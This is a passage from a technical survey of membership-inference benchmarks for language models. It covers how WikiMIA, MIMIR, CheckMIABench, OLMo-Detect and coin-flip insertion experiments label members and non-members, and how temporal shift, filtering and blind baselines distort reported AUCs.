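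The members in the arXiv set are 3,000 documents from the pre-training data of OLMo 3, a fully open model, and come from a collection that ended in April 2023. The non-members are 1,000 papers that Yin and colleagues describe as "released after 2025". They used a search tool to check that none of these papers was in the corpus, so the labels are much more reliable than WikiMIA's. However, the newest members are still well over a year older than the oldest non-members, and most pairs of papers are much further apart.

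For the AIME set, the members are the 120 problems from 2021 to 2024, with solutions, and the non-members are the 30 problems from 2025. Here Yin and colleagues put the members into the training data themselves. They fine-tuned Tulu 2 7B, a model based on Llama 2, on the members mixed with ordinary instruction data. They did the same with a set of olympiad problems that they had split at random, which makes a useful comparison:

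| Attack | arXiv, split by date | AIME, split by date | Olympiad problems, split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.537 |
| zlib | 0.423 | 0.617 | 0.556 |
| Min-K% | 0.644 | 0.758 | 0.532 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.374 | 0.783 | 0.602 |
| Reference | – | 0.678 | 0.703 |
| Sampling | 0.815 | 0.727 | 0.595 |
| ADRA+ | 0.924 | 0.859 | 0.705 |

In the arXiv column, Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.374, well below chance, so a random non-member outscored a random member 63% of the time. Each run used only 64 members and 64 non-members, which gives a standard error of about 0.05 per run, but Yin and colleagues averaged several runs. With reworded texts, the AUC was even lower, at 0.299. Something in the later papers shifts the score in the wrong direction by more than any effect of training.

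The zlib result suggests that the difference may involve compressed size. Members usually have a lower loss, as the AUC of 0.711 indicates, so dividing loss by compressed size can push the AUC below chance only if members also tend to compress to a smaller size. A blind baseline that used only compressed size would probably beat chance on this dataset. The difference in size could come from length, formatting or the amount of mathematics, since the members came from an existing collection and Yin and colleagues gathered the non-members separately.

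Shi, Xiang and colleagues found the same pattern when they introduced shifts on purpose. They took a benchmark with matched members and non-members, replaced the members with a random selection, and reran 14 attacks. On web pages about mathematics, the shift raised the loss attack's AUC by 0.29 and lowered the zlib attack's by 0.31. The largest change for each attack ranged from 0.09 to 0.42, and they found no consistent rule for which attacks would gain or lose. A shifted benchmark can therefore rank attacks wrongly as well as overstate their performance. On the matched academic papers, the attacks that did best overall had an average AUC of only 0.50, though this result was for OLMo 2 and they didn't test ADRA.

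So the 0.924 for ADRA+ on arXiv papers is not a reliable measure of membership inference. It may include a real membership effect, but there is no way to tell how large. The same problem applies to its 0.55 lead over Min-K%++, on a dataset where Min-K%++ scores below chance.

The AIME results raise a similar doubt. Most attacks did much better on AIME than on the randomly split olympiad problems. This could be due to temporal shift, or the model could have learned the AIME problems more thoroughly, since Yin and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high for them. The reference attack, which used Llama 2 here, helps to distinguish these explanations because it largely cancels differences in how predictable the problems are. If the model had memorised the AIME problems more strongly, the reference attack should have done better on them too. Instead, it scored 0.678 on AIME and 0.703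 on the olympiad problems, while the uncorrected loss attack rose from 0.537 on the olympiad problems to 0.711 on AIME.

This suggests that much of the difference comes from the problems rather than the fine-tuning. The comparison is confounded, however, because Llama 2 may have already trained on the 2021 and 2022 problems, which would weaken the reference attack on AIME. Each AIME run also used only 16 members and 16 non-members, for a standard error of about 0.10.

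The random split is the better evidence for ADRA because its members and non-members differ only by chance. On that split, ADRA+ reached 0.705, against 0.595 for plain sampling. The gain is worthwhile, and ADRA+ matches the reference attack without needing a second model, but its score is far below 0.924.

### Blind baselines and machine-written text

None of the four papers that introduced these datasets reports a blind baseline in its main text. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that WikiMIA-24 probably has the same temporal shift as WikiMIA. Yin and colleagues cite the work on blind baselines but don't run one on their own datasets. A blind baseline would probably do well on WikiMIA-25, because an article about an event usually gives the year in its first sentence, and even the 32-word texts keep most of that sentence.

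The omission is strange, because a bag-of-words classifier runs on a laptop. More recent benchmarks do include the check. Wang and colleagues used blind baselines to test their data splits in June 2026, and Shi, Xiang and colleagues reported blind AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52 for all nine of their domains in October. Both teams used fully open models, so they could choose members and non-members that resemble each other. Researchers testing a closed model have fewer options, but they can at least report how well a blind baseline separates the two groups.

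Recent Wikipedia text may also differ from older text because editors have been able to use chatbots since late 2022. Pages from 2025 may therefore contain machine-written text, which pages from before 2017 can't. Language models tend to predict machine-written text well, so it would have a low loss and look like training data. This would lower the loss attack's AUC, whereas unfamiliar names and dates raise it. If one non-member in 20 were machine-written and had a lower loss than every member, an AUC of 0.73 on the other texts would fall to 0.69 overall.

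None of the four papers measures how much of its newer text is machine-written, so the size of this effect is unknown. On WikiMIA-25 the effect was evidently too small to cancel the effect of dates, since the AUCs for Pythia went up. It could matter more on WikiMIA-2024 Hard, where the remaining differences are small. If editors used chatbots to rewrite some of the summaries, that alone could make the newer versions easier to predict and might explain part of the below-chance result for Qwen2.

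### Which models the datasets still fit

The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have stated cutoffs between March and June 2026, so none of these datasets can test them. The older closed models that WikiMIA-25 was built for are close to retirement. As of May 2026, Google's *model versions* page listed October 16, 2026 as the earliest retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic still listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as active in late November, but had guaranteed its availability only until October 15.

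Researchers could build a dataset for the newest Claude models by repeating Yi and Li's procedure with events from July 2026 onwards. If they kept the members from 2015 and 2016, the two groups would be almost ten years apart. Members that old extend the validity period back to 2017, but there is little reason to keep them because nobody needs a new dataset to test a model from 2018. Members from 2024 or 2025 would still cover the newest models and would cut the gap to between one and two years. The shift between the groups would be smaller, but the results on arXiv papers from neighboring months show that some would remain.

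The table gives each dataset's validity period and, in the last column, examples of models whose dates fall within it. Even for these models, the dataset may not be a fair test of an attack.

| Dataset | Validity period | Models it still fits |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Start of 2017 to start of 2023 | Pythia, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 |
| WikiMIA-24 | Start of 2017 to March 1, 2024 | The same, plus Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and GPT-4o for anyone who still has access |
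| WikiMIA-2024 Hard | End of 2016 to start of 2024 in theory, but the end could be years earlier for some articles | None with certainty |
| WikiMIA-25 | Start of 2017 to March 1, 2025 | All models in the rows above, plus gpt-oss, Llama 4 and Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash while Google offers it, but not Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Yin and colleagues' arXiv papers | April 2023 to about the start of 2025 | OLMo 3, whose corpus they searched |
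| Yin and colleagues' AIME problems | Any cutoff before the 2025 exams, if the researcher fine-tunes the model on the members | Tulu 2 and other open-weight models with early enough cutoffs |

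## 2024 to 2026: labels from open training corpora and post-training mixes

A publication date is only indirect evidence of what a developer collected. When the developer publishes the training corpus, a researcher can search it for a given text. Tools such as infini-gram make this practical by indexing a whole corpus and counting how often any run of words appears in it.

Members are easy to find in an open corpus because any text drawn from it is one. Good non-members are harder to find because they must be absent from the corpus but look like something it could have contained. A blog post written after the corpus was collected is certainly absent, but a blind baseline could distinguish it from the members by its date. Researchers have taken suitable non-members from the part of a corpus that the developer held out, from data that a partly trained model hasn't reached yet, and from material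 that the developer had but didn't use.

### Held-out splits and the effect of filtering them

Duan and colleagues used the Pile's random held-out portion for their 2024 test, in which most attacks scored close to chance, and released the texts as a benchmark called MIMIR. Held-out documents can share a lot of wording with the training data, so Duan and colleagues removed those with the most overlap. According to Shi, Xiang and colleagues, MIMIR's filter splits each held-out text into 13-grams and discards the text if more than 80% of them also occur in the training data. Other versions of MIMIR use different n-gram lengths and thresholds.

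However, the filter applies only to non-members. Suppose 40% of the files in a code collection consist mostly of the same licence notice. The filter removes the non-members that contain the notice but leaves the members that contain it. Someone who guesses "member" whenever the notice appears will then identify 40% of members with no false positives, for an AUC of 0.70, without using the model.

Wang and colleagues argue that a developer should remove duplicates from the whole corpus before splitting it at random. Outsiders can't do this for a model that already exists. They also cite Meeus and colleagues' finding that a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some of MIMIR's filtered splits. The same kind of classifier had scored about 0.5 on random splits of the Pile, so the filtering probably created most of the difference. Wang and colleagues don't give the filter setting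 behind the 0.86, but it seems likely to have been strict, because stricter filters remove more ordinary text.

Duan and colleagues had already measured what a strict filter does. They kept only held-out texts with at most 20% of their 7-grams in the training data, and reran the attacks on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. These are the AUCs for the loss attack:

| Source | Ordinary held-out texts | Held-out texts with at most 20% overlap |
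|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.666 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.878 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| General web pages | 0.516 | 0.574 |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.787 |

Both columns use the same model and training data. Some of the increase may be real, since an attack that recognises familiar sentences should do better when the non-members contain fewer of them. But the filter also selects the oddest documents in each source, which have a high loss whether or not the model was trained on similar text. Duan and colleagues say other researchers shouldn't alter their benchmarks this way.

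Even in an apparently clean held-out set, the texts can differ from the training data in ways other than membership. Hallinan and colleagues tested the first OLMo models with members from Dolma, the models' training corpus, and non-members from Paloma, a collection of evaluation texts that the developer had kept out of Dolma. With 900 texts in each group, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.45 on the 1-billion-parameter model, more than three standard errors below chance. Training on a text should raise its score, so something else probably separates the groups. One possible cause is that the Paloma texts came from an older version of Dolma than the members.

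### Data the model has not reached yet

Developers usually shuffle their training examples before training starts, so the examples used early and those used late are random samples of the same pool. If the developer saved a checkpoint partway through, the examples used up to that point are members for that checkpoint, and those scheduled for later are non-members. This gives a random split of a large training corpus, even though nobody planned one.

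Kim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*, used this idea to build a benchmark called OLMoMIA. Its members come from the first 100,000 training steps of OLMo 7B, and its non-members from after step 400,000. They then deliberately made the split less random by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouping similar texts into clusters. They paired member clusters with distant non-member clusters for an easy test and with close ones for a hard test.

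They also proposed EM-MIA, an attack that builds on ReCaLL but doesn't need known non-members as prefixes. It alternates between estimating which texts are members and estimating which work well as prefixes, using each estimate to improve the other.

EM-MIA beat earlier attacks when members and non-members were clearly separable, but every method did poorly when the two groups were nearly identical. This would be expected if the attacks mostly detect differences in subject. A weakness of OLMoMIA is that texts with similar meanings can have quite different wording, and most attacks depend on wording. Wang and colleagues point out that Kim and colleagues didn't run blind baselines to check for this.

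Wang and colleagues published CheckMIABench in July 2026. It applies the checkpoint method to Pythia and OLMo without any matching or filtering:

| | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tested | Step 97,000 | Step 400,000 |
| Members drawn from | Steps 0 to 97,000 | Steps 0 to 400,000 |
| Non-members drawn from | Steps 97,000 to 98,500 | Steps 401,000 to 452,000 |
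| AUC of blind baselines | 0.490 to 0.505 | 0.491 to 0.496 |
| AUC of attacks | 0.487 to 0.513 | 0.490 to 0.521 |

The last non-members come from the end of the first pass through the data, because both models then made a second, partial pass, which would repeat earlier examples.

Wang and colleagues ran unusually thorough blind baselines. They represented the texts in four ways, including word counts and embeddings, and trained three kinds of classifier on each. For Pythia, they trained each classifier on 4,000 members and 4,000 non-members. None did noticeably better than chance, so the condition for a fair test appears to hold.

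No attack had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any size of Pythia. With 1,000 texts in each group, the standard error is about 0.013, so the highest AUC on OLMo 7B, 0.521 for ReCaLL, is less than two standard errors above chance.

One apparent exception is probably luck. MoPe, an attack that compares a text's loss with its loss under slightly altered copies of the model, had a TPR of 2.5% at a 1% FPR on the smallest Pythia model. A random score would do that well once in every 100 to 200 tests, and Wang and colleagues ran 35. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, MoPe's TPR was 0.6%.

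CheckMIABench doesn't rule out that these models retain traces of their training data. A test of this size would often miss a true AUC of 0.52. Wang and colleagues also left out the reference attack, which had done best in Duan and colleagues' experiments, with an AUC of 0.558 on the whole Pile for the largest Pythia model. CheckMIABench's members come from the entire training run, so the model was trained on many of them long before the checkpoint. Duan and colleagues found that attacks do noticeably better on members from the most recent steps.

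The non-members may also be more similar to the members than they seem, because both can come from the same document. Developers pack documents into fixed-length examples before shuffling, so training can reach one part of a long document before the checkpoint and another part after it. Only the earlier part is then a member.

### OLMo-Detect

The checkpoint method can only test an unfinished model, because by the end of training every example in the corpus is a member. It also says nothing about mid-training or post-training data. Shi, Xiang and colleagues wanted to test finished models at every stage, so for OLMo-Detect, released in October 2026, they used texts that OLMo 2's developer could have trained on but didn't. They built the benchmark in five steps:

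1. **Find unused texts from the same source.** Some sources, such as a collection of academic papers, came with a held-out portion. For others, including web pages and code, they used what remained of the original collection after the developer had made its selection.
2. **Correct for quality.** The developer had often kept only texts above some quality threshold, so the remainder is worse on average. Where this was the case, they took non-members from just below the threshold and members from just above it. For web pages, the average quality scores of the two groups were 0.01809 and 0.01811.
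3. **Remove near copies.** They indexed the entire training corpus for each model and kept a non-member only if fewer than 20% of its 13-grams appeared there. The average overlap of the remaining texts was 5.3%.
4. **Choose members that resemble the non-members.** A search program swapped members in and out to make the two groups as alike as possible in vocabulary and, where the dates were known, in time.
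5. **Run a blind baseline.** A bag-of-words classifier had an average AUC of 0.50.

In the fourth step, the program looks for a set of members $A$ that minimises

$$\text{JSD}(p_A, p_B) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{time}}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the frequencies of each token among the members and non-members. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 if these frequencies are identical and 1 if the groups have no tokens in common. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}}$ measures the difference in the average and spread of their dates. Both groups must have the same number of texts and almost the same number of tokens.

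This produced nine domains, each with about 217,000 tokens of members and as many of non-members. Shi, Xiang and colleagues ran 15 attacks that need no labeled examples, and three that do, on the finished OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUC of the eight attacks that did best overall:

| Stage | Domain | Texts in each group | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
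| Pre-training | Web pages | 150 | 0.62 |
| Pre-training | Academic papers | 268 | 0.50 |
| Pre-training | Web pages about mathematics | 151 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training | Code | 156 | 0.59 (Python), 0.64 (Java) |
| Mid-training | GSM8K, a set of school maths problems | 1,040 | 0.88 |
| Mid-training | Stack Exchange posts | 430 | 0.61 |
| Post-training | Instructions with answers | 225 | 0.59 (Aya), 0.62 (WildChat) |
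| Post-training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 113 | 0.50 |
| Post-training | Maths problems for reinforcement learning | 290 | 0.90 (GSM8K), 0.74 (MATH) |

The best attack was zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, with an average AUC of 0.68 over all domains and models. It beat every later refinement, including Min-K%++ at 0.56. The average over the 15 attacks was 0.58. Training an attack on labeled examples hardly helped, since the best of these also reached 0.68 and fell to 0.61 on a domain it wasn't trained on.

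Much of the 0.68 comes from the curated maths problems. The eight best attacks averaged 0.86 on these and 0.59 on everything else. Shi, Xiang and colleagues found that mathematical content alone doesn't explain the gap, because forum posts and web pages about mathematics were hard to detect. Repetition doesn't explain it either, because the web pages in the benchmark appeared an average of nine times each in the training corpus, and the MATH problems only 1.5 times.

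Another possibility is that OLMo 2's developer used GSM8K's training problems at two late stages, mid-training and reinforcement learning, which would partly explain why these attacks work better on GSM8K than on MATH. The attacks look much more useful for finding contaminated exam questions than for finding a publisher's articles, which are closer to ordinary web pages.

The ReCaLL attack had an AUC of 0.10 on GSM8K, far below chance, even though GSM8K was the easiest data to detect. ReCaLL's prefix of known non-members was meant to disturb the model, but the problems all have the same rigid format, so the prefix worked as a set of examples and made the members easier to predict. The score still separated members from non-members well, but it ranked them in the wrong order, and an auditor without labeled texts wouldn't know to reverse it.

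When Shi, Xiang and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups in seven of the domains, every attack's AUC changed significantly in at least three domains. EM-MIA's AUC changed the most, rising by 0.42 on web pages about mathematics, but it fell by 0.17 on academic papers. Attacks based on token probabilities were the most sensitive to the mismatch. The AUCs of four attacks that use altered copies of a text or the model's generated answers never changed by more than 0.12, though these attacks had little success to begin with.

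OLMo-Detect is the most careful of these benchmarks, but its blind baseline is weaker evidence than it looks. The search program matched the two groups' vocabulary, which is all a bag-of-words classifier can use, so an AUC near 0.50 is almost guaranteed. The two groups could still differ in word order or in how often they contain stock phrases. The classifiers were also trained on few texts.

The 20% filter is a likely source of such a difference. It removes non-members with a lot of familiar phrasing but does not filter members, the same fault that Wang and colleagues found in MIMIR. Matching the vocabulary corrects only some of this. An AUC of 0.59 on ordinary text might therefore include some leftover shift, especially as CheckMIABench, which has no filter, produced results close to 0.50. The models, attacks and texts differ too much to show how large that shift is. Sample size is also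 a problem, since the standard error in most domains is between 0.02 and 0.04. Only the curated maths results are far outside that range.

The filter also excluded arXiv from the benchmark, because none of the candidate non-members from that domain passed.

### Known post-training mixes

Post-training mixes are much smaller than pre-training corpora, and their developers often describe how they chose the contents. Researchers can therefore also use as non-members the examples that a developer considered but left out. It matters a great deal whether the developer left out whole datasets or only parts of them.

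Hallinan and colleagues built a benchmark from the mix used to train TÜLU, a family of models based on LLaMA and LLaMA 2. TÜLU's developers had tested about a dozen instruction datasets and kept the ones that worked best. The 924 members come from seven datasets in the final mix, such as ShareGPT and Dolly, and the non-members come from five that the developers left out, such as Self-Instruct and Baize. Hallinan and colleagues matched the two groups on length.

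The loss attack reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.92 on the models based on LLaMA and 0.77 to 0.86 on those based on LLaMA 2. The paper concluded that membership inference is effective on fine-tuning data. But no dataset contributed both members and non-members. Each dataset has its own style, and a model trained on thousands of ShareGPT conversations will predict a new ShareGPT conversation well even if that conversation wasn't in the mix. An attack could therefore reach a high AUC by recognising which dataset an example came from.

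The paper reports no blind baseline for this set. Another easy check would be to run the attack on the original LLaMA, before its training on the mix. If LLaMA already had a lower loss on the members than on the non-members, the two groups would differ for reasons unrelated to TÜLU's training. This control still wouldn't separate learning a dataset's style from memorising its examples. Doing that requires using unused examples from the same datasets as non-members.

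The reference attack's low AUC, between 0.54 and 0.68, does not settle this point. Hallinan and colleagues used the smallest model of the same family as the reference, and the smallest TÜLU had trained on the same mix. Subtracting its loss would cancel much of any real membership effect, along with the effect of style, so the low scores fit either explanation.

Yin and colleagues chose non-members more carefully for Tülu 3, a later model based on Llama 3. Its developers used only part of some large datasets. One of these is Aya, which contains instructions and answers that people wrote in many languages, and another is WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For both, the members are examples in the mix and the non-members are examples from the same dataset that were left out:

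| Attack | Aya | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| zlib | 0.564 | 0.467 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.567 | 0.643 |
| Sampling | 0.613 | 0.569 |
| Reference (Llama 3 8B) | 0.680 | 0.662 |
| ADRA+ | 0.665 | 0.656 |

Members and non-members here come from the same dataset, so an attack can't succeed by recognising the dataset. The loss attack's AUC on WildChat was 0.52, which is close to guessing. The reference attack did better than it had on TÜLU, probably because its reference was a base model that hadn't been trained on the mix.

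The models differ too much to attribute the whole difference between 0.92 and 0.52 to the dataset's style. On the same TÜLU texts, the loss attack's AUC varied by 0.15 from one model to another, and Tülu 3 has a different base model, a much newer mix and further stages of training. Isolating the effect of the non-members would require testing one model with both kinds of non-members, which neither team did. The samples are also small. Yin and colleagues used 64 members and 64 non-members per run, which gives a standard error of about 0.05 for a single run, although they averaged several.

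The Tülu 3 labels may also be flawed. Shi, Xiang and colleagues list the post-training data of OLMo 2, whose developers followed the Tülu 3 recipe. The data for a later stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, includes 84,105 WildChat prompts labeled "unused". If the Tülu 3 model that Yin and colleagues tested went through a similar stage, it had trained on the prompts of some supposed non-members, though with different answers. OLMo-Detect reduces this risk by checking every non-member against the full training data. Its AUCs for the same two datasets, 0.59 for Aya and 0.62 for WildChat, suggest a weak but detectable effect.

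### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Membership has a slightly different meaning in reinforcement learning, where a "member" is a problem that the developer used as a prompt. This is because the model never trains on a reference solution. It writes its own solutions, and training rewards the correct ones.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues describe RL-MIA, a benchmark that Tao and colleagues built for this case in 2025. Tao and colleagues added half of the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions to a reinforcement learning dataset and kept the other half as non-members. They also used two kinds of program-generated logic puzzle, with the puzzles in the training set as members and new puzzles from the same generator as non-members. These puzzles are a good source of labels because researchers can generate as many as they need and the generator doesn't change over time.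 The AIME halves are small, with 15 problems each per year, which gives a standard error of about 0.1.

The Self-Critique attack assumes that reinforcement learning narrows a model's reasoning on the problems it was trained on. It prompts the model for two different solutions and measures how similar the model's uncertainty is as it writes them. On OLMo-Detect's two suitable post-training domains, it had an average AUC of 0.47. This result doesn't refute the assumption, because one of those domains consists of answer pairs rather than reinforcement learning problems, but the attack evidently doesn't transfer well to these domains.

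Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, raises the question of whose text is being detected. Yin and colleagues took a set of problems for which both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had written out their reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on one model's reasoning and used the other's, on the same problems, as non-members. Then they swapped the two:

| Attack | Trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | Trained on Gemini's reasoning |
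|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.551 | 0.698 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.706 | 0.817 |
| Sampling | 0.904 | 0.808 |
| ADRA | 0.984 | 0.852 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for ADRA, 0.970 and 0.869. Either way, these are among the highest AUCs for any fine-tuned model, and differences in subject can't explain them because both groups cover the same problems.

The swap tests whether Qwen simply found one teacher's style easier to predict. If it had, the loss attack would have scored above chance in one direction and below it in the other. It scored above chance in both, so the training did make a difference. But the attack may have detected the teacher's style rather than individual texts, because a student that has read only DeepSeek-R1's reasoning will write like DeepSeek-R1 on any problem, including ones it has never seen. To show that the attack recognises individual texts, Yin and colleagues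 would have needed non-members drawn from the same teacher's unused reasoning. Recognising the teacher may be enough for a company that suspects a competitor of distilling its model.

### What counts as a non-member when texts overlap

Lookup shows whether a corpus contains an exact text, but not how much of a text must be there before "non-member" becomes misleading. MIMIR sets the limit at 80% of a text's 13-grams, and OLMo-Detect sets it at 20%. A 200-word text contains 188 runs of 13 words, so it can include a copied passage of up to 162 words and still count as a non-member under MIMIR's limit, or up to 49 words under OLMo-Detect's.

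Shi, Xiang and colleagues contrast their average overlap of 5.3% with overlaps of more than 30% in MIMIR. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Duan and colleagues' averages are for runs of seven words, which are much more likely to recur than runs of 13.

A lower limit makes the labels purer but the non-members less typical, as the table of filtered Pile texts shows. No limit on 13-gram overlap catches every near copy. If someone replaces every thirteenth word of an article, 92% of the words are unchanged, but the overlap can be zero because no run of 13 words survives.

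To test how attacks treat such near copies, Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each member with a random one. They set the reference attack's threshold to flag 10% of ordinary non-members, and the attack flagged less than 1% of the altered members. The near copies therefore looked less like members than unrelated documents did, presumably because one random token raises the loss so much. Replacing 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning had a milder effect, but the attack still flagged only 4% of the altered arXiv papers and 8% of the altered Wikipedia articles. If a publisher's article exists online in several slightly different versions, testing the wrong version could fail to show that the model was trained on the article.

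Errors also occur in the other direction. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu and colleagues (2025) found texts that a language model could complete word for word, removed them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of them exactly, in part because near copies and shorter overlapping passages remained in the data. These texts were non-members by the usual definition, but a sampling attack would reasonably flag them as members.

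So an exact completion is strong evidence that the model learned the wording from somewhere, but not that the developer's corpus contained that document. Yin and colleagues cite this work to support defining membership by how a model behaves instead of by exact matches. That definition would suit someone checking for contaminated exam questions, because a paraphrased question can also inflate a score. It would be less useful in a dispute about whether a developer copied a particular file. It would also lose the advantage of lookup, because the label would depend on the model whose memory the attack is supposed to test.

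### Which models qualify

Very few models can be tested this way. Pythia and GPT-NeoX come with only their pre-training data, and Shi, Xiang and colleagues found complete data for all three stages only for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Looking for other models to confirm their results, they found just two families that had trained on the same sources and had verifiable non-members: the DCLM-Baseline models, with up to 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion. AUCs for these models were within 0.04 of those for OLMo 2 models of similar size. GSM8K was even easier to detect on OLMo 3, with AUCs from 0.95 to 1.00.

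The largest model tested on OLMo-Detect has 32 billion parameters and the largest TÜLU model has 70 billion, while the leading closed models are probably much larger. The trend with size gives little indication of how well attacks would work on them. On OLMo-Detect, the average AUC rose from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion, but only to 0.61 at 32 billion. Training practice may matter as much as size, because attacks work better on data that appeared several times in training, and developers of closed models rarely say which sources they repeat.

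## 2025 and 2026: membership assigned by coin flip

Most of the benchmarks so far start with a model that someone else has trained, then look for texts that were and were not in its training data. The alternative is to decide membership before training. Researchers collect texts that are new to the model and flip a coin for each one, adding it to the training data if the coin lands heads and leaving it out otherwise.

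This gives the strongest ground truth available. The labels are correct because the researchers assigned them, and the two groups differ only by chance, even in ways nobody has thought to measure, which a blind baseline can't guarantee. The checkpoint method also gives a random split, but it has no second model trained without the members, so researchers can't use it to measure the effect of training on them.

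That second model also matters in disputes over whether a developer trained on a text. Measuring how often an attack would wrongly implicate the developer requires running it on a model trained the same way but without the text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that outsiders can't train such a model, because they don't know the rest of the data or the exact procedure and couldn't afford the computation. They therefore can't put a limit on the false-positive rate, although researchers who control the training can.

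### From canaries to realistic text

The simplest texts to insert are canaries, made-up sequences that researchers add to the training data to see whether the model memorises them. Banaei and colleagues trace the design to a 2019 paper. Copyright traps are a later version, meant for authors and publishers. For *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), researchers spread synthetic trap sequences through the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Documents containing traps made up less than 0.04% of the 3 trillion tokens it trained on. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a variant that adds near copies of a trap instead of exact ones. A language model writes the original trap, so that text shouldn't exist anywhere else.

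Made-up text is almost certainly new to the model, but it may be a poor guide to how models memorize ordinary documents. Banaei and colleagues included synthetic texts, such as shuffled words and random tokens, in their experiment. A single exposure raised the scores of these texts more than twice as much as it raised the scores of real documents. The AUC was still only 0.645, and the scores of some kinds of synthetic text were unstable between training runs.

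In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted realistic text instead. They trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair trained on an ordinary web corpus, and the other on the same corpus with additions such as book passages, biographies and exam questions. They randomly assigned each added text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for small datasets. The texts with zero copies are the non-members. To keep the counts accurate, they also removed from the corpus 7,540 documents that matched an added text.

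Some of the added passages are post-cutoff data, taken from Wikipedia articles about events after the web corpus ends, so the corpus is unlikely to contain them already. Members and non-members are equally recent, so their dates don't distinguish them.

These are the AUCs of Min-K%++ on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-known books | Made-up biographies | Questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test |
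|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.571 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.686 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.813 | 0.892 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 0.987 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| 256 | 0.949 | 0.983 | 0.986 |

Min-K%++ is only a little better than guessing with one copy, but almost never wrong with 64. Its dip at 256 copies is odd, because the plain loss attack reached 1.0 there on all three kinds of text. Perhaps Min-K%++ has little to compare once the model is nearly certain of every token.

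Wei and colleagues also found that memorisation was weaker in the larger corpus for the same number of copies. When they inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, their tests found no memorisation in the finished model. Inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies over the whole run. A developer could therefore have used a text, even repeatedly, without these tests detecting it.

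### Re-running part of OLMo 2's training

Wei and colleagues built their models for research. In October 2026, Banaei and colleagues measured what one document does to a model under a real developer's recipe. They re-ran the whole 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, which was possible because the Allen Institute had released the data, the starting checkpoint and the random seed that fixes the order of the data. They went about it as follows:

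1. They gathered documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts, and grouped them by source and length. Within each group, they sorted the documents by how well the model predicted them before mid-training, and paired neighbors. This gave 7,814 pairs.
2. They flipped a coin for each pair to decide which document to insert and which to hold out.
3. They reconstructed the official sequence of 12.2 million training chunks and replaced 0.2% of them with the inserted documents.
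4. They started from the official checkpoint and ran all 23,852 updates.
5. They compared the result with the institute's own run from the same seed. This "twin" had trained on the same data in the same order, except for the replaced chunks.

A document that was already in the pre-training data would spoil the comparison. Banaei and colleagues therefore searched all 13 parts of the pre-training and mid-training data (8.3 tebibytes) for shared passages of at least 40 words, and replaced 156 documents. The search could have missed paraphrases and shorter overlaps.

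Some pairs tested repetition or edited text. The main results come from the 4,832 pairs of real documents that passed the check and whose member appeared once.

For each document $d$, they calculated the gain, which is the difference between the two models' average log-probability per token:

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{treated}}(d) - L_{\text{twin}}(d)$$

This is the reference score with the twin as the reference model. The effect of membership is the average difference in gain between the inserted document and its partner:

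$$\text{effect} = \frac{\big(\tau(a_1) - \tau(b_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\tau(a_N) - \tau(b_N)\big)}{N}$$

Here $a_1$ is the inserted document in the first pair, $b_1$ is its held-out partner, and $N$ is the number of pairs.

The result was +0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token, which means the typical probability of each token rose by about 2.2%. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

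Random assignment also makes it easy to test whether this could be luck. If training had no effect, each pair's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Banaei and colleagues flipped the signs at random 100,000 times and never got an average as large as the observed one. So a single exposure does have a detectable effect, at least on average.

### Why the trace rarely identifies a document

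With the twin as reference, the AUC was 0.767, but at a 1% false positive rate the attack identified only 3.8% of members. The average effect was 0.0221, while the differences between partners had a standard deviation of 0.0309. Many members therefore gained less than many non-members.

Now suppose someone screens 100,000 documents, 200 (0.2%) of which are members. The attack flags about 8 of the members and 998 of the 99,800 non-members, so its precision is about 0.8% (8 of 1,006 flagged documents).

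Nobody auditing a real model has an exact twin, so Banaei and colleagues tried weaker references as well:

| Reference model | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Another official run, with the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The public checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| None (best attack) | 0.566 | 1.6% |

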